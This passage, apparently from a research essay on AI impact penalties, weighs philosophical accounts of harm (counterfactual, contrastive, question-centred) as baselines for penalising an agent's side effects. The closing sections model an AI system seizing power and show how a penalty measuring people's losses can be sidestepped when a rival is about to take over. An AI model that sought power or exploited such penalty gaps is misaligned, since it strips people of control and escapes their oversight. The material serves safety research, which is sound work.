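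No two real situations are alike in every detail, so a sufficiently detailed model can always distinguish them. The argument therefore leaves open the possibility of a baseline built from facts alone, but it shows that a simulator doesn't determine which facts count, so someone must choose them.

The second premise is also open to doubt. Hanna denies that omission and preemption cases refute the usual counterfactual account, and even researchers who use causal models disagree about which of these cases involve harm. In one example, Alice keeps the golf clubs that would have protected Bob from Eve. Richens and colleagues say she merely failed to benefit Bob, while Beckers and colleagues say she harmed him. Beckers and colleagues treat harm as morally neutral, since a forest fire can also cause it, and think that Richens and colleagues confuse harm with blame.

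This reply helps a philosopher more than a designer. Even if the diner treats the waiter badly without harming him, someone who sends a robot to pay the bill in Chicago still wants it to leave a tip, so if the penalty doesn't account for the custom of tipping, the task reward has to.

Learning the missing information from people seems more promising. Vika suggested learning the weights in a deviation measure this way, and there is plenty of evidence from which to learn customs too. Suppose that 95% of diners in one city leave a \$10 tip, and 5% do in another. Using the average tip as the baseline captures this difference without anyone having to write a rule about tipping. A robot that leaves nothing falls short by \$9.50 in the first city and by 50 cents in the second.

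The same method would fail the enslaved man in Nozick's example, because his daily beating would become part of the baseline. To distinguish a custom from an abuse, the agent needs evidence of what people object to, such as complaints, apologies and laws. In the comments on Vika's post, Koen Holtman makes a related point about an agent whose owner can press a "do-not-like" button. The button sends a single bit, but the owner uses everything they know about good and bad effects to decide when to press it. The agent still needs human input, but the designer can collect it instead of writing it all down.

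### When there is no settled alternative

Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, objects that the usual account can't guide choices. Carlson starts from a principle that seems hard to deny: if one option would benefit you and another would not, you have a self-interested reason to choose the first.

In the main example, you can throw a dart at either of two boards. Board 1 pays \$1,000, and the thin ring around it pays \$1,200, but you aren't skilled enough to hit the ring on purpose. Board 2 pays \$100, and a miss pays nothing. If you hit board 1, you would otherwise have hit the ring, and if you hit board 2, you would otherwise have missed.

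| Throw | Winnings | Winnings otherwise | Usual counterfactual account | Compared with not throwing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board 1 | \$1,000 | \$1,200 | Harm of \$200 | Benefit of \$1,000 |
| Board 2 | \$100 | \$0 | Benefit of \$100 | Benefit of \$100 |

The usual account implies that board 1 would harm you and board 2 would benefit you, though you have no reason to aim at board 2. The last column, which Carlson doesn't discuss, shows that a no-op baseline avoids the problem within a single step. It compares both throws with the same case, so the better throw always ranks higher. Over several steps, however, the stepwise baseline depends on what the agent has already done, which is why the car at the red light chooses badly.

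Carlson considers comparing each action with the best one available. This ranks the boards correctly, but it implies that you harm a stranger by giving her \$1,000 if you could have given her \$2,000. A robot with this baseline would incur a penalty whenever it did less for someone than it could have, even if its task had nothing to do with that person.

Carlson's objection can also apply when nobody acts. A machine picks one of two coins and tosses it. With coin 1 you win \$2,000 for heads and \$1,000 for tails, and with coin 2 you lose \$2,000 for heads and \$1,000 for tails. If the coin would otherwise have landed on its other side, tails on coin 1 harms you and tails on coin 2 benefits you, even though you would rather win \$1,000 than lose it.

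Wingårdh objected in *Synthese* in 2026 that in most ordinary cases of harm, there is no settled fact about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a mugger breaks your arm. If he hadn't, he might have walked away, or he might have used a knife. If neither alternative is the one that would have happened, your broken arm can't count as a harm on the usual account. Wingårdh considers this objection more decisive than the familiar counterexamples, which concern special cases.

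In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, Peet and Pitcovski (2022) reach a similar conclusion from physics. If physical processes involve chance, as our best theories suggest, the standard approach to counterfactuals makes the value of any event range from terribly harmful to highly beneficial. They argue that the usual account can avoid this only with a theory of counterfactuals that lets us ignore atypical scenarios.

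An engineer would assign probabilities to the alternatives. Suppose that if the mugger hadn't broken your arm, there was a 90% chance he would have left you unhurt, which is worth 1, and a 10% chance he would have killed you, which is worth 0. A broken arm is worth 0.5. The alternatives average 0.9, so the average loss is 0.4. The harm formula of Richens and colleagues leaves out the possible gain from not being killed and gives $0.9\times0.5=0.45$.

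Both figures are definite, but the second depends on how the two outcomes are related on the same occasion, which trials can't measure. Wingårdh's objection therefore seems more damaging to penalties that count harm case by case.

### Choosing the comparison to fit the case

Perhaps the baseline can vary with context, as in a proposal by Klocksiem that Carlson discusses. In one example, an attacker breaks a man's legs, and a second attacker, who would otherwise have killed the man, then leaves him alone. If the first attacker knew nothing of the second's plan, the natural comparison is with a world where everybody leaves the man alone, so the attack harmed him. If the first attacker broke the man's legs to save his life, the natural comparison is with his death, so the attack benefited him.

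We need this distinction to handle the theft and the merciful shot. Carlson objects that whether an act harms you should depend mainly on facts about you, not on the other person's intentions. Carlson also argues that context doesn't solve the darts problem, because we might consider only the ring when assessing board 1 and only a miss when assessing board 2.

On a contrastive account, an act harms you only relative to a particular alternative. Ben Bradley objects that almost any act is harmful relative to some alternative and beneficial relative to another, so nobody could obey a rule against harm. A designer avoids this problem by fixing the alternative in advance, as Richens and colleagues do with their default action. Beckers and colleagues reply that a default has little point if any action can serve as one.

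We can also combine baselines mechanically, but the right combination depends on the case. One truncated penalty uses the higher of the starting state and the no-op, and another uses the lower. The patient on the infusion pump starts with a welfare of 9, which falls to 2 if the pump stops. A chess player also starts at 9 and will fall to 7 when her friend wins the game, but a robot could keep her at 9 by knocking over the board.

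| Outcome | Penalty from the higher baseline | Penalty from the lower baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The pump gives the prescribed dose | 0 | 0 |
| The pump stops | 7 | 0 |
| The robot lets the friend win | 2 | 0 |
| The robot knocks over the board | 0 | 0 |

The higher baseline penalizes the pump for stopping, but it also gives the robot an incentive to ruin the game. The lower baseline removes that incentive but lets the pump stop without penalty. The cases differ because somebody installed the pump to prevent the patient's decline, while nobody asked the robot to prevent a defeat at chess. To choose the right combination, the designer must know what people have entrusted to each machine, which is much of the information a required-conduct baseline needs.

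Thieme's *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* develops this approach more systematically. Thieme argues that the usual account fails in cases of preemption, overdetermination and choice because it evaluates every act by the same criterion. On Thieme's account, situations raise prudential questions, and only some acts, the relevant alternatives, bear directly on them. In the darts case, the question is presumably which board to aim at, so hitting the ring by accident is irrelevant and board 1 is the better choice.

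A designer could use this account where the options are clear, as in choosing between drugs. The account is harder to apply to damage that nobody thought to list, such as damage to the vase, because nobody has posed a question about it. Whether leaving a tip is a relevant alternative also seems to depend on whether tipping is customary.

Unruh's hybrid account, which counts bad states as well as losses, handles the flooded kitchen better than the starting-state baseline does. But used as a penalty, it would penalize the robot for every flood and illness within its reach, whoever caused them, and would give it a reason to interfere with all of them. The hybrid account also fails to identify the harm in the tip case, since a reasonably well-off waiter is neither worse off than before nor in a bad state.

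### Giving up harm

Bradley thinks the concept of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and should be replaced by better-behaved concepts. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* doubts both the standard counterfactual account and its causal rivals, and says other accounts have tended to do even worse. Alastair Norcross's position is milder. He thinks there are no fundamental facts about which acts harm people, but that we may keep the word "harm" if we interpret it by context. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against Norcross.

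As Carlson explains Norcross's view, facts about harm are just facts about how good an act's outcome is compared with the outcomes of its alternatives. An agent that could evaluate every outcome correctly could choose the best one without needing a baseline. But designers use side-effect penalties because they can't write down such an evaluation.

Designers could stop using the word "harm" and treat the baseline as an adjustable setting, so they wouldn't need to match anyone's judgment about the Batman case. Lawmakers have less freedom to drop the word. Beckers and colleagues count more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the 2021 proposal for the European Union's AI Act, and report that stakeholders asked for a definition.

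### If the aim is to prevent catastrophe

A penalty may not need to match judgements of harm. Alex Turner gave impact measures two purposes. The first was to stop very capable agents from seizing power, and he expected that a clean solution, if one exists, would not require the agent to understand what people value. The second was to prevent ordinary damage, and he agreed that this would require some of that understanding, for example to tell pigeons from cats.

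This reply removes much of the difficulty. A penalty meant to stop an agent from taking over a country can still do so if it ignores a missing tip or gives the wrong score to a stolen dollar or a bruised dog. The argument from identical structures then loses most of its force, because its examples depend on customs, motives and small losses.

Some counterexamples still matter, and interference matters more than before, because an agent that tried to keep the whole world in its starting state would need enormous control over it. Dangerous inaction also matters once an agent runs something like a power grid. Marklund and colleagues' definition of catastrophe covers this case because it compares the agent's performance with what would happen if people managed without it. Turner's concern about shutdown also remains.

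How preemption affects the penalty depends on whose losses the penalty measures. Suppose people's control over their affairs and an AI system's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals are each worth 10. If the system seizes power, people's control falls to 0 and the system's ability rises to 100. If a rival system seizes power, both fall to 0. With a no-op baseline, the penalties are as follows.

| The system's action | People's loss, truncated | Change in the system's ability, absolute |
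|---|---|---|
| Seizes power when there is no rival | 10 | 90 |
| Seizes power just before a rival would | 0 | 100 |
| Stops the rival without seizing power | 0 | 10 |

If the penalty measures people's losses, a system can seize power without penalty whenever a rival is about to do so, and the rival can reason the same way. A penalty on the system's own ability still applies in full. Attainable utility measures only what the agent can do, so it doesn't penalize breaking a vase on the other side of the planet, but that same feature is an advantage when a rival is about to seize power.

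Holtman doubted that designers could ignore other people's power so easily. In Holtman's view, catastrophe comes when two or more power-seeking parties with different goals meet, so researchers need models rich enough to compare the parties' power. Turner thought the minimal design was an agent that doesn't gain much power for itself. Holtman accepted that such an agent might not need the richer model, but thought researchers might need it to study the agent.

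A penalty strong enough to deter a system from seizing power, Turner's first purpose, may be too weak to prevent small side effects, the second. Suppose seizing power would earn the system 20 extra points of reward and change its ability by 90. With a weight of 0.25, the penalty is 22.5, which is enough to deter it. If breaking a vase changes its ability by 1, the penalty is only 0.25, and the system will break the vase to save half a point.
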